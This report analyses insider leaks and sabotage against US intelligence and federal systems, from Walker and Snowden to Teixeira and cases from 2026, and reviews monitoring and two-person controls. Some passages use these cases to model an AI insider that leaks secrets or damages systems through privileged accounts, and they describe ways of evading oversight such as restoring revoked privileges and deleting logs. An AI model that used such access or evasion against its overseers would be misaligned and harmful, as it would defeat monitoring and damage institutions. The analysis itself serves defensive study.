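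In a Century Foundation article, Gellman examined six examples that the committee gave of Snowden's lying and called four of them plainly false. The committee had written, for instance, that Snowden never obtained the equivalent of a high school diploma, but Gellman had seen the state's record of his test score and diploma number. In a footnote to its full report, the committee mentioned that one of Snowden's associates claimed to have reviewed such records, but it kept the accusation in the summary. These mistakes are about Snowden's life and don't affect the evidence about his copying, but they are a reason for caution about claims the committee makes without showing how it knows them.

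Gellman acknowledges a personal interest, since his own stories were part of the disclosures. He thinks Snowden did much more good than harm, though he does not claim Snowden did no damage.

### Courts, Congress and encryption

The first story in *The Guardian* was about a secret court order that required Verizon to give the NSA its customers' call records every day. The records listed who called whom, when and for how long, but did not include recordings. Secret surveillance had been difficult to challenge in court. In February 2013, in *Clapper v. Amnesty International*, the Supreme Court had dismissed one such case because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was intercepting their communications. The published order solved this problem for some Verizon customers, including the American Civil Liberties Union, which sued within days.

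In December 2013 a judge in Washington found that the NSA's bulk collection of call records was probably unconstitutional, and eleven days later a judge in New York upheld it. In May 2015, in *ACLU v. Clapper*, the federal appeals court in New York ruled that section 215 of the Patriot Act, the law the government relied on, did not authorise the programme, but it did not decide whether the programme was constitutional. In June 2015 Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended bulk collection under that section. Phone companies kept the records, and the NSA had to get a court order based on a specific search term, such as a phone number, to obtain them. The act left in place PRISM, another programme that Snowden had exposed, which collected the communications of foreigners abroad from American internet companies.

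After Gellman and a colleague reported that the NSA was tapping the private links between the data centres of large internet firms, Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and others encrypted those links. Gellman wrote that the agency then probably had to approach the companies through the courts. Clapper counted the faster adoption of encryption as part of the damage, while Gellman asked whether it was a reasonable answer to overreach. Any estimate of the total harm therefore depends partly on whether the person making it thinks the NSA should have been collecting the data.

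Snowden had no authority over any of these decisions. His administrator's account might have let him interrupt a programme for a few hours, but not repeal the policy behind it. He changed what the state did by informing people who could sue, legislate or rewrite software, and they decided how to respond. The phone-records programme ended, while PRISM continued. An insider who can only disclose may therefore have a large effect on a government, but the effect depends on what others choose to do, and the insider can't direct it closely. The same would be true of an AI model that could only pass on secrets.

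### Secure the Net

In June 2013 the NSA began Secure the Net, a programme of reforms, many of them simple. The House Intelligence Committee thought three changes would have greatly reduced the number of files Snowden could take, or stopped him altogether: detecting the misuse of automated copying tools, disabling discs and drives on computers whose users did not need them, and requiring two people for any transfer of data to removable media.

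The last of these is a form of two-person control, which requires a second authorised person to take part before an action can go ahead. The NSA also adopted it for entry to data centres and machine rooms. In its instructions accompanying an intelligence budget law, the committee told the agency to apply a two-person rule to its most powerful administrators. The rule is meant to stop someone like Snowden, who acted alone, but it would do less against someone who could persuade the second person. Snowden had already persuaded colleagues to give him their credentials.

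In June 2015 the NSA told Congress that it had finished 34 of its 40 reforms. The Department of Defense Inspector General then audited seven that dealt with privileged users and published the results internally in August 2016:

- The NSA had completed two. It had sorted administrators into three tiers with different levels of access, and had counted them.
- It had partly completed another two, the two-person rule for data centres and a second login check for administrators.
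- It had not effectively completed the remaining three, which were to monitor everything privileged users did, to reduce their number, and to reduce the number of staff allowed to copy data to removable media.

The auditors visited four sites and found unlocked server racks at three of them, in Texas, Utah and North Carolina. Someone who gets past the two-person rule at the door, or enters with a legitimate companion, can do a lot at an unlocked rack.

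The NSA's most revealing failure was not reducing the number of privileged users and people allowed to copy data to removable media. Before the leak, the agency did not know how many privileged users it had. Officials had kept the list by hand in a spreadsheet, which they could no longer produce for the auditors. The list of people allowed to use removable media had become corrupted in the months before Snowden left. In 2014 the agency made everyone who wanted that permission apply again. It then compared the number of applicants with its old guess, declared a reduction and marked the reform complete. Over the following year, the numbers of people with that permission and of privileged users both rose steadily.

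The auditors blamed the lack of an overall plan. NSA officials told them they had cared more about acting quickly than about assessing particular risks. In its formal reply, the agency said the urgency of June 2013 had made its approach reactive, and called its progress "a good news story". The auditors acknowledged improvements, as Government Executive (2017) reported when a version of the audit became public, but they concluded that the reforms had not fully met their aim of making it harder for insiders to take data out.

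Administrators are difficult to restrict because the agency cannot run without them. The NSA told the auditors that its mission changed daily and that its technical staff had to adapt constantly, so every limit on their access slowed them down. The House committee reported that four of the Secure the Net reforms were still unfinished in August 2016, more than three years after the first story. It also cited recent security breaches at the NSA, which by then had lost control of some of its hacking tools.

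## Insiders whose access yielded more than documents

The hacking tools that the NSA lost can do a different kind of harm from the reports that Manning and Snowden copied. Readers of a report need soldiers, lawyers or hackers of their own to act on it. An exploit is code that uses a flaw in a program to make someone else's computer run commands it should refuse. Whoever gets a working copy can use it against any machine that still has the flaw, without the agency's staff or approval. An insider who can only read and copy files can therefore give away a working weapon.

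Contractors have also wrecked government systems they worked on, and a Navy communications specialist sold the Soviet Union the means to read the fleet's messages. These cases are the best test of the claim that insiders only disclose.

### Martin and Pho: tools taken home

Harold Martin, an NSA contractor, took classified material home for two decades. Officials called it perhaps the biggest breach of classified information on record, according to Reuters' *NSA contractor sentenced to prison for huge theft of classified U.S. data* (2019). The Justice Department's *Former Government Contractor Sentenced to Nine Years in Federal Prison* says agents found the material in his home and car. Prosecutors estimated that he had about 50 terabytes of data, though they did not claim that all of it was classified. He pleaded guilty to wilfully keeping national defence information, and a judge sentenced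 him to nine years in prison in July 2019. Reuters reported that officials never found proof that he had shared any of the material.

According to the Justice Department, Nghia Pho worked from April 2006 as a developer in Tailored Access Operations, the hacking division that later offered Snowden a job. AP's *Md. ex-NSA worker sentenced for taking secret documents home* (2018) reports that he told the judge he had taken secret material home to work there and earn a promotion before he retired. The judge sentenced him to five and a half years in prison.

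Pho apparently meant no harm, but John Demers, the head of the Justice Department's national security division, said that Pho had made some intelligence capabilities unusable (UPI, 2018). This could be true even if no foreign service ever saw the files. If an agency cannot rule out that an adversary has studied a tool, it has to assume that the adversary can recognise the tool and stop using it. The files could also plausibly have left Pho's house through antivirus software. In 2017 the Russian company Kaspersky acknowledged that its software had copied code for NSA-linked tools from a home computer in the United States, and newspapers linked the computer to Pho.

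Both men copied a great deal, as Manning and Snowden did, but prosecutors did not show that either man passed anything on. An agency can therefore lose its tools simply because an insider is careless with them.

### Schulte and the CIA's hacking tools

Joshua Schulte wrote hacking tools for the CIA until 2016. He abused his administrator's privileges to take the agency's files and sent them to WikiLeaks that year, according to Nextgov's *Ex-CIA officer and WikiLeaks source sentenced to 40 years for largest breach* (2024). Prosecutors said at his trial that managers had removed some of his privileges after a quarrel with a colleague. They said that in April 2016 he secretly restored them, returned a server to an earlier state in which he still had access, copied its backups and deleted the logs of his actions. Unlike Manning, who copied files that her account could open, Schulte altered a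 system and destroyed records, though only to steal files and hide the theft.

WikiLeaks started publishing the material in March 2017 under the name Vault 7. Over eight months it released more than two dozen groups of documents on how the United States broke into foreign networks, according to the Deccan Herald.

Senator Ron Wyden released a redacted version of the CIA's own review, the October 2017 *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report*, in 2020. The task force found that the unit that built the tools had put building them ahead of protecting them. Staff shared administrator passwords, and the unit had no effective controls on removable media, although the Defense Department had disabled disc writing on most of its Secret network five years before the theft. The unit had recorded so little about its users that the task force could say only that the thief had taken between 180 gigabytes and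 34 terabytes.

The CIA did not know about the theft until WikiLeaks published, about a year later. The task force acknowledged that if the thief had given the data to a foreign state that kept quiet, the agency might still not know. Because this admission comes from the victim, it is strong evidence that the public cases are a skewed sample.

Estimates of the harm differ widely. The government called the damage "catastrophic", and a former CIA deputy director called the leak a "digital Pearl Harbor" at the trial, but Axios' *Ex-CIA hacker who leaked secrets to WikiLeaks gets 40 years in prison* (2024) describes the leaks as "largely inconsequential" because most were instruction manuals for old tools. These assessments may be measuring different kinds of harm. Schulte gave WikiLeaks the weapons themselves, but WikiLeaks said it was holding back the working ones, and with few exceptions it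 published descriptions of the tools and not the code, so strangers gained little they could use. The CIA still had to treat every tool as exposed, and prosecutors put the cost to the agency at hundreds of millions of dollars.

A jury convicted him in 2022, after an earlier jury had failed to agree on the main charges. In February 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years. The sentence covers contempt of court, lying to the FBI and child pornography offences as well as the leak, according to the Justice Department's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison*.

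### The Shadow Brokers, WannaCry and NotPetya

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers put some of the NSA's hacking tools online and offered to auction more. On 14 April 2017 it published EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in how Windows computers share files. Microsoft had issued a fix a month earlier, but many owners had not installed it.

Two attacks followed within eleven weeks. WannaCry, in May, encrypted files on victims' computers and demanded payment. It used EternalBlue to spread between computers without anyone clicking on anything, and reached more than 200,000 of them in about 150 countries. NotPetya, in June, looked similar, but its victims had no real way to recover their data. It started with a corrupted update to a Ukrainian accounting program and spread to companies around the world. The White House blamed North Korea for WannaCry and the Russian military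 for NotPetya.

Most estimates of the cost are rough, and the firmest ones cover only some of the victims:

| Attack | Whose losses | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry | National Health Service in England | £92 million | UK Department of Health and Social Care, 2018 |
| WannaCry | worldwide | billions of dollars | White House, 2017 |
| NotPetya | three American victims | nearly $1 billion | US indictment of six Russian officers, 2020 |
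| NotPetya | worldwide | about $10 billion | a former White House adviser, speaking to *Wired*, 2018 |

The leaked exploit was not the only cause of these losses. NotPetya also stole passwords from the machines it infected and used them to reach others, including some that had Microsoft's fix. But without the exploit, WannaCry's creators would have needed another way to spread it and would probably have struggled to find one as good. The losses are much easier to trace than any harm from Manning's or Snowden's documents, because a company knows when its computers stop working.

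Nobody has publicly established where the Shadow Brokers got the tools. Packet Storm's *NSA Employee Gets 66 Months After Bringing Home Hacking Tools* calls it "likely" that their release included Pho's material, but Pho admitted only to keeping the material. Investigators also looked at Martin, whom they arrested two weeks after the group first appeared, but prosecutors never charged him with supplying the group. The source may not have been an insider. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a hacking group, which others have linked to China, had used versions of some of these tools before the Shadow Brokers published them. That group may have captured the tools when the NSA used them in an attack.

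The episode therefore shows what a leaked exploit can do, but it cannot be counted as an insider case. The same thing could have happened with tools that insiders had certainly taken if Schulte's recipient had been less careful, or if Pho's home computer had been less private than he assumed.

### Das and the Army Reserve's personnel system

Mittesh Das, a contractor, damaged a government system without leaking anything. From 2012 he was responsible for a program at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, that handled pay and personnel records for nearly 200,000 Army reservists. In 2014 the Army gave the work to another company, which was to take over on 24 November. Before the handover, Das hid a logic bomb in the program, which is malicious code set to start running later, in this case after the handover.

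Army staff had to find the code, remove it, restore the lost information and functions, and check the rest of the system in case Das had hidden more. The Justice Department put the cost at about $2.6 million. A jury convicted him in 2017, and in 2018 a judge sentenced him to two years in prison and ordered him to pay $1.5 million.

Das didn't need access to the system when the damage began, because he had already changed its code. Closing his account when he left would therefore have made no difference. A second programmer might have caught his changes by reviewing them before they went into use. Such a review would extend two-person control from discs and doors to code.

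### The database deletions of February 2025

The twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter worked as engineers for Opexus, a company in Washington that supplied software to more than 45 federal agencies and stored data for some of them. Both had been to prison for earlier hacking offences. Sohaib had taken passport and visa information while working as a contractor at the State Department, and the brothers had planned to install a device there that would give them remote access, so they could make and sell false passports, according to Bloomberg News' *Hack of Contractor Was at Root of Massive Federal Data Breach* (2025).

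Opexus did not know this when it hired them. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation found out when it checked Sohaib's background before letting him work with its records. Sohaib told Bloomberg News that the clearances he needed had never come through. By his account, then, the brothers were insiders without clearances. The databases were also not on a classified network.

Opexus fired both men on a video call on 18 February 2025. It shut down Sohaib's account and left Muneeb's open. The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2026) sets out the next hour and a half:

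| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| about 4:50 p.m. | Opexus disables Sohaib's account |
| 4:55 | Sohaib fails to log in, and Muneeb tells him that he is still connected |
| 4:56 | Muneeb locks other users out of an agency's database and deletes it |
| 4:58 | Muneeb deletes a working database of the Department of Homeland Security |
| 4:59 | Muneeb asks an AI tool how to clear the system logs after deleting databases |
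| 5:52 | the deletions end, at about 96 databases |
| 6:22 to 6:28 | Muneeb copies 1,805 files of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission to a USB drive |

He deleted a database every 35 seconds on average. Many held records of Freedom of Information Act requests, and others held agencies' investigation files. The security firm Mandiant, which investigated for the company's side, had counted only 34 deletions. Prosecutors used the figure of 96 at trial.

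A federal agency's analysis of Mandiant's findings compared the brothers' tactics to those of hackers working for a state, but the indictment describes more ordinary methods. Muneeb had an administrator's account that nobody had closed, and the brothers asked an AI tool for database commands they did not know. A capable model in Muneeb's position would not have needed to ask, but for the model, as for Muneeb, the account would have mattered more than skill.

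The recovery was slow and incomplete. Two systems that agencies used to manage their records went down, and Opexus found that some data was permanently lost. Some agencies told people that every information request filed over four days in February was lost. At the Export-Import Bank, which finances American exports, the outage affected requests filed over a month. A year later Bill Cassidy, chairman of the Senate HELP Committee (2026), was still asking Opexus whether it had recovered the databases. The indictment gives no total cost and alleges only that the loss exceeded the legal threshold of $5,000.

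Mandiant found no malicious activity apart from the events around the firing, but it missed an earlier intrusion. On 1 February, more than two weeks before the firing, Sohaib looked up the password of someone who had complained to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and gave it to his brother Muneeb, who used it to get into that person's email, according to the Justice Department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*. Prosecutors say that Muneeb took about 5,400 usernames and passwords from the company in all. Opexus noticed the deletions because its customers' systems stopped working, whereas copying a password causes no such disruption.

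On 15 April 2026 both brothers signed plea agreements. Muneeb pleaded guilty to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud, according to the Justice Department's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*. Sohaib did not complete his plea, because he answered "no" when the judge asked whether he was pleading guilty by his own choice. Judge Rossie Alston let prosecutors show the jury the statement of facts Sohaib had already signed, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026). On 7 May the jury convicted him of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, password trafficking and illegally possessing firearms, for which he faces up to 21 years. Muneeb has since written letters from prison trying to withdraw his plea, Sims reports in *Two brothers deleted 96 federal databases after being fired*. The court first set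 Sohaib's sentencing for 9 September. The Justice Department's case page, updated in July, lists a sentencing hearing on 16 December but does not say which brother it is for.

### Walker and the Navy's cipher keys

John Walker, a US Navy warrant officer who worked in communications, did his damage decades earlier and without a computer network. In the late 1960s he walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington and offered to sell secrets, and he kept selling them until the FBI arrested him in May 1985. After he retired from the Navy in 1976, he got the secrets through others, chiefly Jerry Whitworth, a Navy radioman. He also recruited his brother and son.

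The most valuable things Walker sold were key lists. The Navy's cipher machines scrambled messages using settings that usually changed every day, and a key list gave the settings for the days ahead. Designers assume that an enemy will eventually capture a machine, so the secrecy of the messages depends on the keys. Anyone with a machine, the right list and a recording of the radio traffic could read everything the Navy had sent with those settings. Walker therefore gave the Soviet Union the means to read messages he had never seen, including some not yet written, whereas Manning could pass on only the reports she had copied.

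Vitaly Yurchenko, a Soviet defector, told American officials that the keys had let Moscow decipher more than a million messages, a number outsiders cannot verify. In a statement for Whitworth's sentencing in 1986, Rear Admiral William Studeman, the director of naval intelligence, wrote that the spying could have had "war-winning implications for the Soviet side" if war had broken out. The Soviets could have read the fleet's orders as they went out and learned where its ships were going and how they planned to fight. Studeman was helping prosecutors argue for a long sentence, which gave him a reason to stress the worst case, but his conclusion follows fairly directly from what the keys made possible. Because no war came, nobody can know whether the Navy would have noticed in time and changed its ciphers.

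The scheme lasted about 17 years because the Navy did not know about it and kept using the same systems. Publishing the material would have ended it within days. The FBI learned of the scheme only because Walker's former wife reported it. Walker received a life sentence, and Whitworth received 365 years.

In principle, someone with the keys and a machine could also have sent false messages in the Navy's cipher. No public evidence shows that the Soviet Union tried this. The Americans would have learned from a forged order that their ciphers were broken, and the Soviets would have lost a source that was worth far more while it stayed secret.

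### Which cases break the pattern

Like Manning, Snowden and Teixeira, Walker and Schulte did harm mainly through disclosure. The effects could have been much worse, because others could use what they disclosed. Walker gave away keys that opened future messages, and Schulte gave away code that could break into computers. Martin and Pho come closest to the leakers in what they took, although on the public evidence neither gave it to anyone.

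Das and the Akhters are exceptions to the pattern of trusted insiders only disclosing information. They set out to damage systems and succeeded, but they damaged pay records and information requests, not a weapon or a classified network. Weapons and classified networks may be better protected, the people who work on them may have other motives, or the government may not publicise sabotage there. The public record is too thin to choose between these explanations, but it does show that insiders' intentions explain part of the pattern. Snowden, for example, could have damaged the NSA's systems and apparently never tried.

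None of these insiders commanded forces. Walker knew the fleet's cipher settings but could not order a ship to move, and Schulte was not charged with using the CIA's tools on anyone. The insiders who did more than pass on information did it by acting on computers, which carry out a valid command from a valid account no matter who typed it. A ship's crew would have expected an order to come from someone entitled to give it.

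## Teixeira and the cases since, 2022 to 2026

Jack Teixeira was the youngest of the three best-known leakers and had the most junior job. He was an airman first class in the Massachusetts Air National Guard who maintained computers for the 102nd Intelligence Wing at Otis Air National Guard Base. His account let him read JWICS, the Top Secret network, though none of his duties required him to know what was there.

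The Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023) is the fullest account of what went wrong. The investigators studied the unit and left Teixeira's motives to the FBI and the Justice Department. They finished in August 2023, before he pleaded guilty, so they describe his actions as alleged. He has since admitted the main ones in court.

### An account without a need to know

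Teixeira enlisted in September 2019 and received his clearance for Top Secret and compartmented intelligence in June 2021. His job title referred to cyber defence, but in practice he laid fibre-optic cables and helped the unit with its technical needs, according to CBS News' *Air Force watchdog finds alleged Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira's unit "failed"*. He also fixed other people's classified workstations, which required a JWICS login that also opened the intelligence reports on the system. The inspector general thought a technician needs the system but not its contents. Nobody had set up the accounts to reflect that difference.

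Teixeira's background check turned up some negative information. Officials weighed it against the rest of his record and cleared him. They don't routinely pass such details on, so his unit never learned of it. The inspector general thought there were signs that he could have been monitored more closely from the start.

The public summary leaves out what the check found. Prosecutors described some of his history in the *Government's Supplemental Motion in Support of Pretrial Detention* (2023). His high school suspended him in March 2018 after a classmate overheard him talking about Molotov cocktails and guns at the school. He said he had been discussing a video game, but other students disagreed. The local police refused him a firearms card that year because of the remarks. When he applied again in 2020, he cited his government position of trust as a reason to trust him with a gun.

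### From typed extracts to photographs

The FBI believes Teixeira began posting classified information in February 2022, while the Justice Department's *Former Air National Guardsman Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison* puts the start in January. He posted it on Discord, a chat platform popular with gamers, in a group that discussed wars and world affairs. He used a secure workstation at the base to run hundreds of searches for documents unrelated to his work. At first he retyped what he read.

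Around January 2023, Teixeira started posting photographs of the documents. The inspector general reports that he feared being caught transcribing them at work, so he took documents home and photographed them there. His caution probably made the leak worse, because a photograph of a page with Top Secret markings is much more convincing than a retyped paragraph, which strangers can easily dismiss as invention.

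Teixeira administered the Discord group and invited members to ask for specific information. In March 2023 he told them he had "decided to stop with the updates". By then other users had passed some of the material on, and he could not get it back, just as Manning could not get back the cables.

*Pentagon Leaks*, from the security newsletter Pwn All The Things, estimates that the whole collection came to about 300 photographs. Manning's leak included 250,000 cables. However, Teixeira's documents came mainly from the daily brief for the Joint Chiefs of Staff and a CIA update, which analysts had already condensed for the most senior readers. They were also only weeks or months old and concerned a war still going on. The number of documents is therefore a poor guide to how much an insider has given away.

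### Four incidents in the unit

Colleagues noticed Teixeira reading intelligence four times. The table follows the inspector general's account.

| Date | What colleagues noticed | What the unit did |
|---|---|---|
| July or August 2022 | He was viewing intelligence on Top Secret sites | Told his supervisor, but wrote nothing down |
| 15 September 2022 | He was viewing intelligence again and writing on a sticky note | Told him to shred the note and to stop research he had no need to know, and wrote a memo |
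| 25 October 2022 | At a briefing he asked very detailed questions and tried to answer others | Ordered him to stop his "deep dives", and wrote a second memo |
| 30 January 2023 | He was viewing intelligence again, against orders | Wrote a third memo and told security officials a much milder version |

Nobody checked what the sticky note said or whether he shredded it. At the October briefing he claimed that the information he was quoting was also available from open sources, but the people present apparently did not believe him. After the January incident, security officials received neither the memos nor an accurate description, so they did not investigate.

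The inspector general concluded that three people in the unit understood their duty to report and intentionally failed to do so. Some members feared that security officials might "overreact". Teixeira was also serving on federal orders, so his unit had to coordinate any formal punishment with a squadron at Joint Base Andrews in Maryland. Some supervisors avoided this by writing informal memos, and an airman could receive several of these without anyone senior noticing.

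The U.S. Air Force's *Results of Investigation into A1C Texiera's Unit* reports no evidence that Teixeira's chain of command knew of the disclosures. His supervisors had seen a young technician reading more classified material than his job required, and most people who do that are only curious.

The inspector general estimated that a proper report would have shortened the leak by several months. This seems right, but a report would not have prevented the leak, because the first incident came about five months after the FBI thinks the posting began. The September and October incidents matter most, because if security officials had cut off his access that autumn, he would probably never have posted the photographs that made the leak famous.

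### Printers, night shifts and rules

Teixeira worked nights in a crew of three. When no intelligence mission was running, the crew were the only people in the secure facility, and their main job was to check the heating and air conditioning and answer the phones. Some tasks left one of them alone for hours. The unit had no controls that would flag a print job and no rules about what people could print. The inspector general found that anyone on the night shift could have printed large quantities from JWICS without being detected.

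The controls on discs introduced after Manning's leak did not stop Teixeira, who could take information out on paper. Restricting one way of removing information does little if another is open and unmonitored.

The investigators also found that some staff believed a clearance and an account entitled them to look at anything they could find on JWICS. The guidance encouraged this confusion, because most of it still relied on the holder of a document to turn readers away. The inspector general called this "insufficient" for digital information and preferred a newer principle, found in only some of the rules, that people may acquire only what their duties require. Like the terms of use that Manning signed, this principle depends on readers choosing to obey it.

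The unit also encouraged its technicians to attend weekly intelligence briefings, under a scheme called "know your why", so that they would understand why the network had to keep running. The inspector general judged this improper because the briefings contained more highly classified information than the technicians needed. The briefings also made it harder for a colleague to ask Teixeira what he was doing on an intelligence site.

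Inspectors held group sessions with 199 members of the wing, and 80 per cent of them thought the security training was ineffective. Members described people leaving classified terminals unlocked and following one another through secure doors. The wing's own inspection data had shown problems since 2020.

### Arrest, discipline and sentence

The documents reached the press in early April 2023, after users had copied them from Discord to Twitter, 4chan and Telegram. The FBI arrested Teixeira on 13 April, about a week later and some fourteen months after his first posts. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin admitted that the Pentagon did not know exactly where on the web the files had been or who had seen them.

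In the days before his arrest, Teixeira told another user to delete all messages and pass the instruction on. Agents found a smashed tablet, laptop and Xbox in a dumpster at his home, and the Discord group had disappeared. He had told a colleague that his phone flew out of his truck window and that a lorry ran over it. The only destruction in the case was of evidence against him. He maintained the wing's computers and could presumably have damaged them, but there is no public evidence that he tried.

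The U.S. government's motion to detain Teixeira quotes him writing online that he wanted to "kill a [expletive] ton of people". He also asked for advice on which rifle would be easy to fire from the back of an SUV, and he kept several of his own guns beside his bed. Prosecutors were arguing that he was too dangerous to release, so they chose the worst of what he wrote, and he may not have meant it. Nobody has suggested that his access to a Top Secret network brought him any closer to a military weapon.

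From September 2023, the Air National Guard took action against 15 people, from staff sergeant to colonel, for dereliction of duty. Colonel Sean Riley, who commanded the wing, lost his command. Senior officers also took the intelligence group off its mission, which it did not resume until May 2024, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air National Guardsman Teixeira Gets 15 Years for 'Exceptionally Grave' Leak* (2024). Teixeira's leak thus led the Air Force to suspend an intelligence unit's work for about a year.

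Teixeira pleaded guilty in March 2024 to six counts of wilfully retaining and transmitting national defence information. In return, prosecutors agreed not to bring further Espionage Act charges. On 12 November 2024 Judge Indira Talwani sentenced him to 15 years in prison and three years of supervised release. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira sentenced to 15 years in US prison* reported that she told him it was "truly unfortunate" that others had not done more to stop him.

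At a court-martial in March 2025, Teixeira pleaded guilty to obstructing justice, and prosecutors dropped a charge of disobeying orders. He received a dishonourable discharge and no extra time in prison, according to ABC News' *Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira pleads guilty to obstructing justice at court-martial*.

Teixeira's explanations changed. According to the FBI, he told agents that he wanted to boost his ego, impress his online friends and set the record straight about the war. He apologised at his sentencing, but at his court-martial four months later he said he had meant to expose the Biden administration's lies about Ukraine, and asked the Trump administration to review his convictions. The first explanation fits his conduct better, because he began by sharing the material in a private chat group, which is not usually where someone trying to inform the public would start.

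### Ukraine, allies and sources

The documents surfaced while Ukraine was preparing a counteroffensive, raising fears that Russia would benefit. They covered troop movements and the schedule of Western arms deliveries, and showed how short of ammunition Ukraine was. In The War Zone's *Damage Assessment From Major War Plans Leak Underway In U.S., Ukraine*, Kyrylo Budanov, the head of Ukrainian military intelligence, said his staff were checking the files. The Kyiv Independent's *Pentagon leak makes Ukraine change plans, reveals intel community vulnerability* (2023) reported that Ukraine was changing its plans, but noted that the ammunition shortage and the coming attack were already known.

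Others expected little effect. In The Kyiv Independent's *Retired US General* (2023), Ben Hodges, a retired American general, said the leak was unlikely to affect the counteroffensive. A Ukrainian battalion commander told The Christian Science Monitor that his soldiers would have to liberate their country with or without a leak.

Ukraine's counteroffensive failed to make substantial gains, but this is weak evidence that the leak did harm. American analysts warned in early February 2023, two months before the documents became widely known, that it might fall "well short" of Ukraine's aims, so they had other reasons to doubt it. Russia may have learned something useful from the files, but nobody has publicly shown that it won ground because of them.

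The political harm is better documented. An account in Common Dreams (2023), based on interviews with American officials and hundreds of documents, found that the bleak forecasts clashed with Washington's optimistic public statements and hurt its relationship with Ukraine. As with Manning's cables, much of the damage came from readers learning what officials privately thought.

Among allies, the main embarrassment was that the United States had apparently spied on South Korea and Israel, and Task & Purpose reported strained relations with both. Experts told The Kyiv Independent that they expected strong alliances to survive the public complaints. The leak also raised concerns about countries that were secretly helping Ukraine. One document listed Serbia, which is officially neutral, among the states that had agreed to supply weapons, and Serbia's defence minister quickly denied supplying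 any. Douglas Lute, a former American ambassador to NATO, suggested in The Columbian that such governments would now take fewer risks. If he was right, the number of shipments lost as a result would be almost impossible to count.

The claims about intelligence sources are the most serious and the hardest to check. The documents showed that the United States had been able to warn Ukraine of Russian attacks in advance, which would give Moscow a reason to look for the source of the warnings. Joshua Levy, the acting US attorney in Massachusetts, said after the sentencing that the leak had caused "immediate operational damage" and had exposed intelligence-gathering methods. He also said one document described a foreign adversary's plot to kill Americans overseas.

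Levy gave no example of a lost source in the remarks that Air & Space Forces Magazine reported, and he said the full extent of the damage would not be known for several years. The government does not appear to have released a damage assessment, even a heavily redacted one like the task force's report on Manning. The documents were so recent that the loss of some sources is plausible, but outsiders have only the prosecutors' word for it.

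### Rahman, Laatsch, Perez-Lugones and Brinksman

Asif Rahman had worked for the CIA since 2016, most recently as an analyst, and had Top Secret access. On 17 October 2024 he printed two Top Secret documents about Israel's plans to strike Iran, photographed them and sent the images to people who had no right to them. The images were on social media the next day. He then deleted work from his Top Secret workstation, apparently to hide the leak, but kept opening documents until his arrest, TRT World reports. The FBI arrested him in Cambodia on 12 November, 26 days after he printed the documents, according to the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *Man Charged in Leak of Classified Documents About Israeli Military Plans*. He pleaded guilty in January 2025, and a judge later sentenced him to 37 months in prison.

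Nathan Laatsch was an information technology specialist with a Top Secret clearance in the Defense Intelligence Agency's Insider Threat Division. In March 2025, unhappy with the Trump administration, he emailed an offer of classified information to a "friendly foreign government", which was Germany according to a Washington Post report cited by ClearanceJobs. In a sting, the FBI arranged for him to leave material at an agreed spot, and agents arrested him there on 29 May. He pleaded guilty on 26 August 2026 to transmitting national defence information, according to ALXnow's *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government*. Public accounts of the plea give no total for what he took.

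Aurelio Perez-Lugones, a systems engineer and IT specialist, had worked for a government contractor since at least 2002 and held a Top Secret clearance. The Justice Department's *Maryland Man Indicted on Unlawful Transmission and Retention* alleges that between October 2025 and January 2026 he repeatedly opened classified reports, printed or copied their contents, and carried them out of a secure facility, and that a reporter used the information in at least five articles. After sending one document, he allegedly wrote that he was "going quiet for a bit" to see whether anyone asked questions. The FBI arrested him on 8 January 2026, about three months after the first alleged disclosure. Two weeks later, a grand jury indicted him on five counts of transmission and one of retention. The charges had not been tested at trial when the department announced the indictment.

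Ian Brinksman's case is the most recent. He worked for a government agency from 2020 and for one of its contractors from 2022, as a developer with access to Top Secret and compartmented intelligence. The FBI arrested him on 23 October 2026 after a referral from the CIA, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Government Contractor Arrested for Allegedly Leaking National Defense Information* (2026). Prosecutors say he gave secrets to a romantic partner who published a newsletter on Substack. The complaint describes five reports he opened between 11 March and 1 October, none of them connected with his duties. The charge remains unproven, but if the allegations are true, he went on for about seven months.

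Brinksman's official work included moving data between classified and unclassified systems, according to Fakti's *FBI Arrests CIA Contractor for Leaking Secrets on Substack*. Keeping those systems separate depends on the people who do this work. The published allegations do not include leaking information through those transfers, and investigators instead examined a notebook on his desk with parts of several pages torn out.

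The FBI also arrested Ashley Tellis, a government employee, in October 2025 for allegedly keeping classified material unlawfully. In April 2026 it arrested Courtney Williams, a former Army employee with a Top Secret clearance, for allegedly passing classified information to a journalist and others. The Justice Department announced charges in both cases, but charges are not findings of guilt. Like the four cases above, these concern taking or passing on information, not damage to a system.

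### Whether monitoring improved after 2023

A 45-day military-wide security review by the Pentagon in 2023 concluded that the "overwhelming majority" of service members with classified access were trustworthy and that the department needed to clarify its regulations. Unclear rules contributed to the problems at Otis, but they do not explain Teixeira's conduct, since he had signed several agreements to protect secrets and carried on after two direct warnings.

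The Air Force announced more specific changes, including stricter enforcement of need to know for electronic and printed material, more layers of physical protection, clearer duties to report worrying behaviour, and a revised process for handing over security records when someone transfers between units. Nextgov's *USAF cracks down on 'need to know' violations* (2023) linked the changes to the inspector general's finding that staff had confused access with need to know. The announcement gave no results, so it shows little beyond what the Air Force intended to do.

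The later cases are a rough test, though they happened in other agencies and companies and can't show whether the Air Force's reforms worked. Rahman still printed two Top Secret documents and got their contents out. If the charges are true, Perez-Lugones did something similar for about three months, and Brinksman opened five reports unrelated to his work. People with clearances could evidently still read well beyond their duties, and nobody stopped them at the time.

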